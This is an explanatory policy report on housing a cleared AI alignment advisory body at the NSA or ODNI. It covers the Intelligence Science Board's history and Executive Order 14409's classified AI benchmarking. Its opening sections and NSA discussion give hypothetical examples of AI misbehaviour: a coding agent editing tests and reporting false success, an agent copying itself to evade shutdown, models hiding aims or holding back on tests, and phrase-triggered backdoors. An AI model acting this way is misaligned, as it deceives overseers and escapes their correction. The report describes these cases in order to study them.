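# Placing a Cleared AI Alignment Advisory Body within the US Intelligence Community

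## The proposal and the parts of US intelligence it concerns

A cleared AI alignment advisory body would be a standing group of outside researchers who hold US security clearances, read classified material about artificial intelligence (AI), and advise the government on it from inside one of its intelligence agencies. The Intelligence Science Board, which gave the intelligence agencies scientific advice from 2002 to 2010, is a precedent. The open questions are whether AI alignment needs its own board and, if so, which agency should house it. The two main candidates are the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the work of all the agencies.

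Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent edits the tests so that the broken program passes, and reports success. Nobody attacked the system, and it may well have been able to make the repair, but it pursued passing tests instead of the working program the programmer wanted. Behavior when nobody is watching matters because if an agent behaves well only under observation, its test results are misleading.

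Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop an AI system. For example, an agent with access to a company's servers could copy itself to a rented machine that the company does not know about, and the copy would keep working after engineers shut down the original. A poorly aligned system can still be under control. The programmer with the doctored tests can still read them, undo the change and switch the agent off.

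### What a cleared advisory body does

Members of such a body only advise. They may read intelligence reports and test results, question the officials responsible for them, and give their own judgement to whoever asked for it. They do not collect intelligence, license models or order a laboratory to stop work.

The familiar American model is JASON, an independent group of scientists that has advised the government since 1960. Finkbeiner's *JASON past, present, and future* (2011) described 30 to 40 members, mostly prominent academics and all with top-secret clearances, who met for six weeks each summer to answer questions from five to ten government sponsors. The group took only specific, answerable questions, gave technical answers, and stayed out of policy. It has already studied AI; the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* includes a January 2017 study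 of AI research for the Defense Department.

Outsiders have difficulty learning whether officials act on this kind of advice. JASON does not formally track what happens to its studies, and most of them disappear into classified programmes. Finkbeiner found one clear case, in which the Pentagon cancelled an army rail gun programme after JASON concluded that nobody could make the weapon small enough for a tank.

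An advisory body also needs a host, the agency that charters, pays, houses and tasks it. JASON's history suggests how much depends on the host's goodwill. Around 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency that supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, told the group to admit three people of DARPA's choosing. JASON refused, and DARPA ended the relationship. A more senior Pentagon office then took the group on. Finkbeiner concluded in 2011 that a government seeking disinterested advice wants an adviser "independent enough to divorce you", and she thought JASON's position secure. In 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the competition for JASON's next contract. An official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists did not know why.

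JASON survived that too and was still producing studies in 2026. But it had several paying sponsors and allies higher up the defence hierarchy. It also picks its own members, whereas the comparable groups in Finkbeiner's account owe their existence to a sponsor that helps choose theirs. A board chartered by the NSA or ODNI would, by default, depend on its sponsor in the same way, and it might have only one source of funding.

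### Who collects, who analyses and who coordinates

The US intelligence community consists of 18 organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists two as independent agencies, ODNI and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The other 16 are in six government departments: nine in Defense, two each in Justice and Homeland Security, and one each in State, Energy and the Treasury.

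The agencies that collect intelligence differ mainly in method. The CIA gathers it openly and secretly, including through human sources. The NSA intercepts signals, meaning communications and other electronic emissions. The National Reconnaissance Office builds and runs intelligence satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency works out what is where on the ground. If a foreign company were building a very large AI data centre, one agency might photograph the site, another intercept the engineers' messages, and a third have a source who works there.

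Analysts put such pieces together and say what they probably mean. The CIA does this for the president and other senior officials, and the Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign armed forces for policymakers and the US military. The smaller offices serve their own departments. The Treasury's, for example, concentrates on threats relevant to the Treasury's mission. Several agencies both collect and analyse intelligence, often in the same building.

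The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), whose staff is ODNI, coordinates the intelligence community. Congress created the post in 2004, after the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended that the head of the CIA no longer manage the whole community as well. The director is the president's principal adviser on intelligence, sets priorities for collection and analysis, and oversees the National Intelligence Program, the larger of the two intelligence budgets. Congress appropriated $106.3 billion for intelligence in 2024, including $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024). The rest went to the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for the tactical needs of the armed forces.

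The NSA draws on both budgets because it intercepts communications for commanders in the field as well as for the president and diplomats, who usually need different ones. Congress therefore lists the NSA by statute as a member of the intelligence community, though it remains part of the Defense Department. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* page describes it as a combat support agency whose analysts, linguists and engineers deploy to hostile areas. The NSA also protects sensitive government systems from intrusion. An advisory body there would work inside a Defense Department agency that gets its national intelligence priorities from the DNI, whereas ODNI belongs to no department.

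### "Artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence"

The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, which is why the NSA's own pages list the agency under the Department of War.

The other change is to what executive agencies call AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14434. The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits. The rule covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not cover statutes, and agencies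 need not rewrite earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants.

Federal papers now use "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" with the same meaning, because the order has for now adopted the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. An email spam filter would seem to meet this definition. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every intellectual domain, but a federal office with "Super Intelligence" in its title need not have anything to do with such a machine. The official meaning may change, because the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has 60 days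 from the signing, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition.

Several offices relevant to the advisory body use the new wording in their names. The NSA's AI Security Center is now the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. Since the autumn, reports have referred to the Commerce Department's civilian model-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as CAISSI. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force under the DNI, was created under that name in October 2026. Documents from before the change keep their original titles. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is still titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register.

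### Clearance, need-to-know and compartment

A clearance is the government's finding that a person can be trusted with classified information up to a stated level. The highest level is top secret, but even someone who holds it cannot read everything.

One limit is need-to-know, the requirement that a person's official duties call for the particular information. U.S. Army guidance makes this a condition of access, along with a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement.

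The other limit is the compartment, a set of classified information open only to named people, even among those with the highest clearance. Compartments commonly protect sources and methods, such as the informant, tapped cable or broken code behind a report. Entry requires separate formal approval and, in effect, a briefing on the compartment and its handling rules, which a security glossary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2008) calls indoctrination. Under the same office's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information*, the DNI is responsible for protecting sources and methods and for setting uniform standards of access to compartmented intelligence.

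A security clearance alone would not give the advisory body's members access to everything they might need. For example, a machine-learning professor with a top-secret clearance who joins the body to examine a classified test of AI hacking ability can read the test, because her task requires it. She cannot read an intercepted message from a foreign AI laboratory, because she has no need to know what it contains. If the host then asks her whether that laboratory is in trouble, she acquires that need. But if the message is in a compartment, she still cannot read it until someone with authority over the compartment approves her by name and has her briefed. The body's usefulness would therefore depend on which compartments its host could open to members, and how quickly.

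### What the body might be asked, and what has to be weighed

Three questions show the range of the work:

- Is a given model safe to run on classified networks?
- Has a foreign laboratory lost control of an AI system?
- Does a classified test of AI models measure what it claims to measure?

Ordinary security engineers can address part of the question about classified networks by looking for ways an attacker could get in or extract secrets. Alignment researchers would also study what an agent does when there is no attacker. They would ask whether an agent that meets a file it has no permission to open, halfway through a task, stops and asks or looks for another way to get at it, and whether it does the same when it has no sign that anyone is checking.

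If a foreign laboratory lost control of an AI system, the evidence would probably reach Washington in fragments, such as an alarmed message between engineers, a computing centre going offline, or strange traffic from the laboratory's network. A fire, a theft, a drill or a deliberate government operation could produce much the same evidence. Intelligence analysts know how far to trust each source, and alignment researchers should know better than most what a misbehaving system looks like from the inside. JASON has done comparable work. In 2009, ODNI asked it to study whether North Korea had the technical ability to build and operate a uranium enrichment plant. But the physics of centrifuges was far more settled than the science of alignment is, so this precedent may make the proposal look more promising than it is.

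The question about tests arises because the government has begun to keep some of its AI testing secret. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a machine-written summary in a policy database that an editor has not yet reviewed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and its scores can be misleadingly high or low. A model may do well on a hacking benchmark because it can hack, or because the answers were in its training data. It may do badly because it lacks the skill, because the test software was broken, or because it recognised the test and held back. Telling these explanations apart requires examining the tasks and the records of individual runs. Any competent researcher can do this for a public benchmark, but only people to whom the government has given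 access can do it for a classified one.

The main reason to place researchers inside the agencies is access to information about foreign AI. A researcher outside government can read a foreign laboratory's papers and test the models it releases, but has no access to intercepts, satellite tasking or informants' reports. If a laboratory wants to hide an accident, these sources may provide the only evidence of it.

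A consideration on the other side is that classified science cannot go out for peer review, as Finkbeiner notes. Scientists normally find one another's mistakes by reading, repeating and attacking published work. Without that scrutiny, the small, isolated groups of government scientists who produce classified work can drift away from reality. In one such case, in 2008, staff of an ODNI committee asked JASON about the security significance of high-frequency gravitational waves. JASON concluded that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong", that no threat could exist, and that hypothetical threats of this sort generally need independent vetting. Cleared outsiders work under the same secrecy, and a few dozen of them are a poor substitute for a whole research field, so although the episode can be read as an argument for using them, few people could have corrected them if they had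 been wrong.

Agencies sometimes withhold even unclassified findings. Congress required JASON to review research on how plutonium ages in nuclear warheads, and JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) is the unclassified summary. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, first released it with every line blacked out, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*. The full text came out in August 2026. It found that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that the problems so far do not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argued that this weakened the case for making new warhead cores. The organisation campaigns against the programme, and its argument overstates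 the effect, because the summary also recommends establishing production capabilities as an option for the future. The passages that NNSA withheld included JASON's advice that certain statistical analyses of ageing data undergo "rigorous external peer review".

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community* page, however, commits the intelligence agencies to distinguishing classified from unclassified information and to considering the public interest when they classify. An advisory body could use those principles to press for publication of any harmless parts of its work, though the agencies would still decide which parts those were.

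## The Intelligence Science Board, 2002 to 2010

The Intelligence Science Board received its charter in August 2002, more than two years before the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) existed. ODNI opened on 21 April 2005, according to an ODNI fact sheet (2010). The board therefore began by advising the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who led the intelligence community before the DNI. A board report from April 2004, *The State of Science and Technology Analysis in the Intelligence Community*, has the DCI's office on its cover and lists the DCI as the official whom the board advised. The next such report, *The Intelligence Community and Science and Technology* (2006), names the DNI in place of the DCI.

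The board's work seems to have changed little when it moved from the DCI to ODNI. In December 2004 it wrote to the DCI's deputy for community management about privacy, security and technology, and in February 2006 to ODNI about the same subject.

The board had about 25 members, according to *Intelligence Science Board*, a page kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Their fields included the physical and biological sciences, information technology, information policy and law. Anthony Oettinger, who also chaired a Harvard programme on information policy, was the board's chairman in 2006. Its mission was to give the intelligence agencies outside expertise and "unconventional thinking", early notice of scientific advances, and studies that their own staff lacked the skills to do.

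The board's mission also included building links with the scientific world. J. Richard Hackman, a psychologist who studied teams, was a member (*Collaborative Intelligence*, Berrett-Koehler). The board produced a report on analytic teams in February 2005. Hackman also ran a Harvard research project on how to design and lead teams in the intelligence agencies (National Intelligence University, 2024). The project is the kind of link the mission called for, though the board may have had no part in arranging it.

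### How questions reached the board

Members could propose studies. Under ODNI, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Associate Director of National Intelligence for Science and Technology could also request them. Every study needed the agreement of both the board and that associate director, so either could refuse one, and ODNI could block a study it found awkward. Under the same rule, an alignment body's host could stop it from examining the host's own tests of AI models.

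The board's speed varied widely. For the 2004 report, Lawrence Gershwin, the intelligence community's senior officer for science and technology, wanted a task force to meet in February 2003 and report within six months, but the report is dated fourteen months after that planned start. In June 2006, Eric Haseltine, then the associate director, gave the board four months to analyse the spread of science and technology abroad, and it took about five. In January 2008, Congress asked for a review of the National Cyber Initiative, a plan to defend government computer networks. Four members read the documents, interviewed officials and finished in three weeks.

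The 2004 task force found that very few analysts, "often one", had technical expertise in a given subject. A lone expert's mistaken assumption can go unchallenged, so the task force recommended competing analyses to test basic assumptions. It also wanted the agencies to recruit leading scientists from outside, clear them, and have them work alongside analysts for at least two years. The scientists would then return to their old jobs with their clearances intact. They would give the agencies more sustained help than a board that meets occasionally, but few leading researchers may be willing to leave their own work for that long.

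In the same report, the task force also doubted that intelligence agencies could be well placed to warn policymakers about some fields, however much the agencies improved. Its example was genetics, where commercial research was spreading around the world and everything of value was probably in the public literature. AI research is also commercial and global, so the same doubt applies to it, except where a laboratory hides its work.

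### The study of interrogation

The board's best-known work, *Educing Information* (2006), examined the agencies' own interrogation methods. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American interrogators were questioning prisoners in Afghanistan, Cuba and Iraq with little research to guide them. In the prologue, Robert Fein, the board member who chaired the study, traced this gap to the CIA's experiments with drugs and hypnosis in the 1950s and 1960s, because the scandal over them discouraged systematic research for decades. He wrote that many interrogators after 2001 had to "make it up" as they went, and that this may have contributed to the abuse of prisoners.

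Staff at civilian and military intelligence agencies asked for the study around 2005, according to reporting by the journalist Spencer Ackerman that Reason summarised in *If I Break Someone, How Do I Know He Told Us Everything?*. The sponsors included the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Counterintelligence Field Activity, a Pentagon office (FAS, 2007).

Most of the people involved did not sit on the board. Fein worked with one senior colleague from MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, and another from the Counterintelligence Field Activity. Eleven government specialists from the FBI, army intelligence and other agencies advised them. A separate group of seven senior advisers included Oettinger, two other Harvard professors and a vice president of Goldman Sachs. A dozen authors, including psychologists, lawyers, engineers and intelligence officers, wrote ten papers and a bibliography.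 Their subjects ranged from lie detection and police interrogation to theories of negotiation.

The study used "educing information" to mean interrogation, debriefing and drawing out information in conversation. It examined which methods work, mostly leaving law and ethics aside, and found very little direct evidence about any of them. Randy Borum, who reviewed the behavioural science, found almost no empirical studies of whether interrogation techniques, harsh or gentle, get accurate and useful information from uncooperative people.

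In *Educing Information* (2007), a review of the book for the CIA's journal, the political scientist Loch Johnson identified the book's main conclusion on coercion, which was that pain, threats and other coercion are unlikely to produce good information. This conclusion rested more on the judgement of experienced professionals than on rigorous tests, though some related research suggested that sleep deprivation, fatigue, isolation and discomfort make a person's answers less accurate. The study therefore showed that nobody had established that coercion works, but it did not show that coercion never works.

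The case for non-coercive methods was also incomplete. Several authors thought an interrogator might do better by building rapport and treating the interview as a negotiation in which each side has something the other wants. Johnson found this promising but noted that nobody had tested it thoroughly. The contributors kept asking for more research, so Reason's writer exaggerated in calling the study practically a cry from the heart against torture.

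The study could be published because it was unclassified and much of its material was already public, including academic research and a 1963 CIA interrogation manual available since the late 1990s. The Defense Department's security reviewers also cleared the papers by former department employees. The National Defense Intelligence College, a Defense Department school, published the book in December 2006 with a notice that the views were the authors' own.

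Publication let outsiders criticise the work before the board finished its second phase. Johnson objected that the work paid too little attention to ethics and foreign policy, and suggested adding an ethicist to the team. The second report, *Intelligence Interviewing*, appeared in April 2009 with teaching papers and case studies. In it the board recommended that democracies learn more about non-coercive interviewing, according to FAS's *DNI Advisors Favor Non-Coercive “Intelligence Interviewing”*. The board had thus turned a survey of weak evidence into teaching material, but this does not show how many interrogators used it.

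The study is a good precedent for asking outside experts whether an agency's methods are supported by evidence. An alignment body could ask the same question about a classified test of AI models. The study is a much weaker precedent for granting security clearances, because the published work needed little secret information. The board's classified studies might support clearances better, but the public cannot read them.

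### What outsiders can tell about its influence

Almost all the board's products were classified, as Steven Aftergood, who ran the secrecy project at FAS, wrote in *A Few Intelligence Science Board Reports* (2009). Even unclassified reports could take years to appear. The board finished a paper on information sharing in November 2004, but the public first saw it in 2009, after ODNI released it under the Freedom of Information Act. In the paper, the board described "an astonishing number of groups and activities" working on information sharing with little coordination, and concluded that "we aren't even sharing information about information sharing."

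Within about a year, the interrogation study had a publisher, named authors and a review in a professional journal. The information-sharing paper was also unclassified, but it had none of these until someone asked for it. Any plan for an alignment body that relies on publishing its unclassified work would need to specify a publisher and a deadline.

At least one of the board's unclassified reports was still unreleased in June 2009, when Aftergood believed the public had them all. ODNI released that report, the 2006 report on science and technology, with some deletions in December 2010, two years after another of his requests. It was marked "For Official Use Only", a label agencies put on unclassified papers they do not want to circulate freely. The CIA did not release a redacted copy of the 2004 report until September 2018, with the names of the task force's members blacked out.

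The released reports contain some possible signs of influence. In 2006 the board endorsed a plan, which the DNI had already announced, to create a research agency for the intelligence community. The government created the agency, later called the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). The board may still have affected the details, since it urged the DNI to double the budget of the programmes that the agency would absorb and to draw half its staff from private science. An outsider would need to see the budget and staffing decisions to know whether the DNI followed this advice. FAS judged the board's report largely derivative of earlier studies.

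In *Technical Challenges of the National Cyber Initiative* (2008), its three-week review for Congress, the board wrote that the initiative's planners had taken many of its earlier concerns "to heart". This may well be true, but it is the board's account of its own influence, and other advisers had raised some of the same problems.

The cyber review also shows how hard it can be for such a board to be independent. Congress had asked the DNI's own advisers to judge a programme that the DNI was promoting. They strongly supported it and warned that oversight should not delay its launch. The parts of the review now public do contain real criticisms, for example that the supposedly national plan dealt mainly with federal networks and that its measures counted steps taken instead of progress made. Congress would face the same difficulty if it asked an alignment body at the NSA to assess the NSA's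 benchmarks.

FAS considered the interrogation study the board's most important and influential product. The study was certainly independent for one that intelligence agencies had sponsored and partly staffed. But FAS did not name, in its assessments, any order, manual or training course that changed because of it. The published study cannot have led to the Army's new field manual on interrogation, because one of its commentaries describes the manual as already existing.

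Agencies can also fail to act on correct advice. The 2004 task force noted that many of its basic recommendations had appeared in a 1999 plan by the DCI, which responded to an outside review in 1998. The agencies had not pursued them aggressively enough. Similarly, an alignment body could show that a test was broken and the agencies might still not fix it. If both the test and the criticism were classified, few outsiders could press for a repair.

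### The board's abolition

James Clapper became the fourth DNI in August 2010 and had disbanded the board by October. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform After Five Years* noted that some observers still thought the DNI's office was unnecessary.

*DNI Disbands the Intelligence Science Board* (2010), in Aftergood's newsletter Secrecy News, gave the fullest account. An ODNI official told the newsletter that Clapper had carried out a "zero base review" of all outside advisory boards, in which each board had to justify its existence afresh. He intended to have one Senior Advisory Group and to convene task forces on particular issues when he needed them, some perhaps with expiry dates.

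The figure of 20 abolished boards is less certain. It comes from one unnamed participant in the board's studies, who understood that Clapper "will be disbanding all 20 of his advisory boards". A few days later, Physics Today's *ODNI disbands Intelligence Science Board* (2010) repeated the number as fact, but its only source was the newsletter.

The official reason was efficiency. An ODNI spokesman said the decision was a step towards a smaller standing bureaucracy, not a rejection of scientific advice. His denial suggests that people were worried it was a rejection, although the newsletter did not quote any such critic. Clapper's reasoning was sensible, if limited. Twenty boards can easily duplicate one another's work, and the Intelligence Science Board itself had complained about uncoordinated groups in its paper on information sharing.

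Little is public about the replacement. The unofficial database LittleSis, in *Board Memberships*, lists a DNI Senior Advisory Group that covered policy, industry practice and technology breakthroughs. One group with a remit so much broader than science probably could not have followed a single technical field closely.

Scientific advice from inside the agencies continued. The 2004 law that created the DNI also created a committee of the agencies' principal science officers. The committee was still active in December 2011, when it drew up the principles described in ODNI's *Scientific Integrity* (2011). Its basis in statute may have protected it, but it also cost little to keep because its members were already government employees. For the same reason, they could not provide the independence of outside advisers.

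### Continuity and temporary task forces

The board survived the largest reorganisation of US intelligence in decades, then ceased to exist within months of a new director's arrival. Congress could make an alignment body harder to abolish by establishing it in law, but the body would still need money, questions to work on and access to information.

A temporary task force may be enough for a single well-defined question. The Intelligence Science Board used small task forces for its 2004, 2006 and 2008 reports, but each could draw on people and knowledge the board already had. In the cyber review, the four members cited nine of the board's reports, letters and meetings, the oldest from August 2002, and said they were building on earlier work in the field. The second interrogation report came more than two years after the first, and a temporary task force might have dissolved by then.

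Alignment work would often need this kind of memory. If a new model behaves better than its predecessor on a classified test, people who examined the earlier version can compare the two sets of records directly. A new group would first have to find the earlier records and learn how the old test worked.

A new group would also need clearances. The 2004 task force described finding, recruiting and clearing outside scientists as "a daunting task". In 2006 the board complained that the agencies kept talented recruits "in limbo" while they waited for their highest clearances. If a foreign laboratory appeared to have lost control of an AI system, a DNI who relied on temporary task forces could convene one that day, but alignment researchers without clearances could not read the intelligence about it.

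## The National Security Agency as host

The NSA already has an AI security unit and cleared staff who test classified networks by trying to break into them. Since June 2026, it has also had the deciding role in a secret test of commercial AI models. An alignment panel there would start with evidence and colleagues that a new task force would have to find. But the agency's AI security work is mostly about attackers, and it is also a keen customer for the models that the panel would examine.

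### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. According to *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, Clark's Defense Department news report from a year later, the center brought together the agency's AI security activities. It was to develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, said it could be most useful in protecting intellectual property and in defending models so that people use them properly.

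The center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The NSA says its purpose is to promote the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems (the government's classified and military networks) and in the companies that supply the armed forces. Its staff look for vulnerabilities in AI systems, work with companies and outside experts, and write and promote security guidance. University researchers can therefore already work with the center, but partners see only what it chooses to share.

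The center's published guidance gives some idea of its interests. In November 2023 the NSA and partners in Britain and elsewhere issued guidelines on building AI systems securely. Guidance published in April 2024 advised defence companies and government offices that run AI made by others. In May 2025 the center covered the security of the data used to train and operate AI systems, and in December 2025 the NSA joined other agencies in guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as power generation. Guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions themselves, followed in 2026. Agentic AI is the closest of these subjects to alignment, because an agent with real permissions can do harm through its own choices as well as when an attacker tricks it.

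### What the center's definition covers

The NSA defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The definition goes on to describe practices that protect training data, models and abilities from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". This is much narrower than the first phrase, which on its own could cover most of alignment, including a coding agent that tampers with its tests.

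On the narrower reading, somebody causes each failure. A system learns the wrong thing when an intruder plants false examples in its training data, does the wrong thing when it obeys an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page, and reveals the wrong thing when a user coaxes secrets out of it. Alignment researchers study some of these problems too.

The definition leaves out failures that come from ordinary training. If a developer rewards a model for answers that human graders like, for example, the model can learn to please graders instead of being accurate, even though nobody has attacked it. A more serious case is a model that conceals its aims, behaving well when it expects people to check and pursuing something else when it does not. "Revealing the wrong thing" fits this case especially badly because the model reveals too little.

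In practice the gap may be smaller than the wording suggests. An adversary might corrupt a coding model's training data so that the model writes sound code until it meets a certain phrase, then inserts a flaw. Finding that flaw is clearly the center's job. If the same behavior arose by accident, it would leave much the same evidence and some of the same methods might find it, so the center's staff probably have skills that alignment researchers could use. But a security team that found no intruder might reasonably close the case, even though alignment researchers would still need to know why the model behaves this way.

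AI companies already distinguish misuse from misalignment. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". The company also added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. The center's definition clearly covers misuse, but an alignment panel's charter would have to add misalignment explicitly.

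### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The officials are the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA Director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

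These officials had to consult the White House chief of staff (acting through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. The Commerce Secretary acts through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so the civilian side of government had some say in building the benchmark. Other agencies take part "as appropriate". The order does not name the DNI.

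The process must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA Director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Commerce is missing from this second list. The order does not make clear whether the NSA Director sets the threshold, decides which models pass it, or does both. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the NSA as setting the threshold, while Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the director as deciding which systems meet it. The order sets no deadline for deciding on a particular model and has no appeal procedure.

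A designation under the order would go roughly as follows:

1. A developer approaches the government about a model that is still under development.
2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with the classified benchmark.
3. The NSA Director consults the listed officials and decides whether the model is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
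5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, so the public might not get it until some time later. A draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Thirty days should be enough to run a fixed set of hacking tasks, but that is a short time to find a behaviour that a model rarely shows, especially if the model hides it.

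One clause of the order could give outside researchers some access. It directs the officials to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not specify who decides what is appropriate. It also covers only assessments, while a researcher checking whether the benchmark works would need the tasks and the records of individual runs. Researchers could not sue for access, because the order creates no enforceable rights. Members of an alignment panel would do better to get their access from the panel's charter than from this clause.

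The last part of the section says that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or approval process for new models. Defense One describes the order as prohibiting such a process, but the wording leaves any other legal powers as they were. The government used one of these powers in the same month, when it imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic. The controls shut down the company's frontier models for nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

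A voluntary arrangement can become hard to refuse even without such powers. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that companies that stay out may face informal pressure, especially once their competitors have joined. It also noted that foreign developers may have trouble at home if they submit models to an American signals intelligence agency. For that reason, a panel at the NSA would probably see few unreleased foreign models unless the agency obtained them by other means.

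### How the government has carried out the order

The White House said that the voluntary framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people expected to be able to read the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

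According to Defense One, the White House told developers in August that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers. The exclusion of open-weight models matters less for those already on the internet, because the NSA can download them without anyone's permission. But the NSA gets no access to them before release, and once a model is public nobody can recall every copy.

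On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that "we want access to all the models". He said there were many conversations with frontier model companies, but he did not name them or say whether any had supplied an unreleased system. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or using one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba's remark is therefore good evidence that the agency wants access, but it does little to establish what access the agency had by then.

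At least one company has since confirmed taking part. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before release. He said the review was voluntary but "we of course did it", and he called the process productive. He did not say what the reviewers found, or whether they looked at anything besides hacking.

The agency and the companies also exchange information outside these reviews. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said that AI developers had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that officials had assessed the matter with the companies. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports their conclusion that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA may therefore be among the first to hear when a company finds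 something alarming about its own model.

### What an alignment panel would gain

The most obvious advantage of the NSA as host is its access to the models, which it can get through the voluntary framework and its own contracts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, although the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the agency's contract with Anthropic is to keep the model away from Americans' data.

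The type of access matters as much as the number of models. Researchers who send questions to a company's service see only the answers. Studying what happens inside a model would require either its weights (the numbers that training produces) or the company's agreement to run the experiments itself. Researchers would also want the version that customers use. Testers of hacking ability often prefer a version with weaker safeguards because it shows what the model can do at its worst, but that version may be a poor guide to how the released model behaves when nobody is watching it.

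Access can also end suddenly. In June 2026, after the export controls took effect, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A panel comparing two versions of a model at the time would have had to stop because of a dispute unrelated to its work. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

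The NSA also has red teams, staff who find a system's weaknesses by attacking it with permission, and they have used Mythos against the government's own networks. This work became known when Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An editor at The Economist later reported that a US official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a test of internal networks. The red teams know a great deal about what a model can do to a network, but it is not public whether any of their staff study what a model does without being asked.

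Computing power is a weaker reason to place the panel at the NSA than it may seem. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May that the shortage of top-tier chips was especially acute for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had not budgeted enough in earlier years for suitable facilities. They run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. Alignment experiments can need thousands of repeated runs, and the panel would compete for machines with analysts who have urgent work.

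Threat intelligence is harder to find outside the NSA. The agency's cybersecurity directorate collects intelligence and defends networks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). If a foreign group were tricking American AI agents into leaking files, the people who intercepted the group's messages and the people who had to protect the agents could work in the same directorate. A panel there could learn which failures real adversaries exploit.

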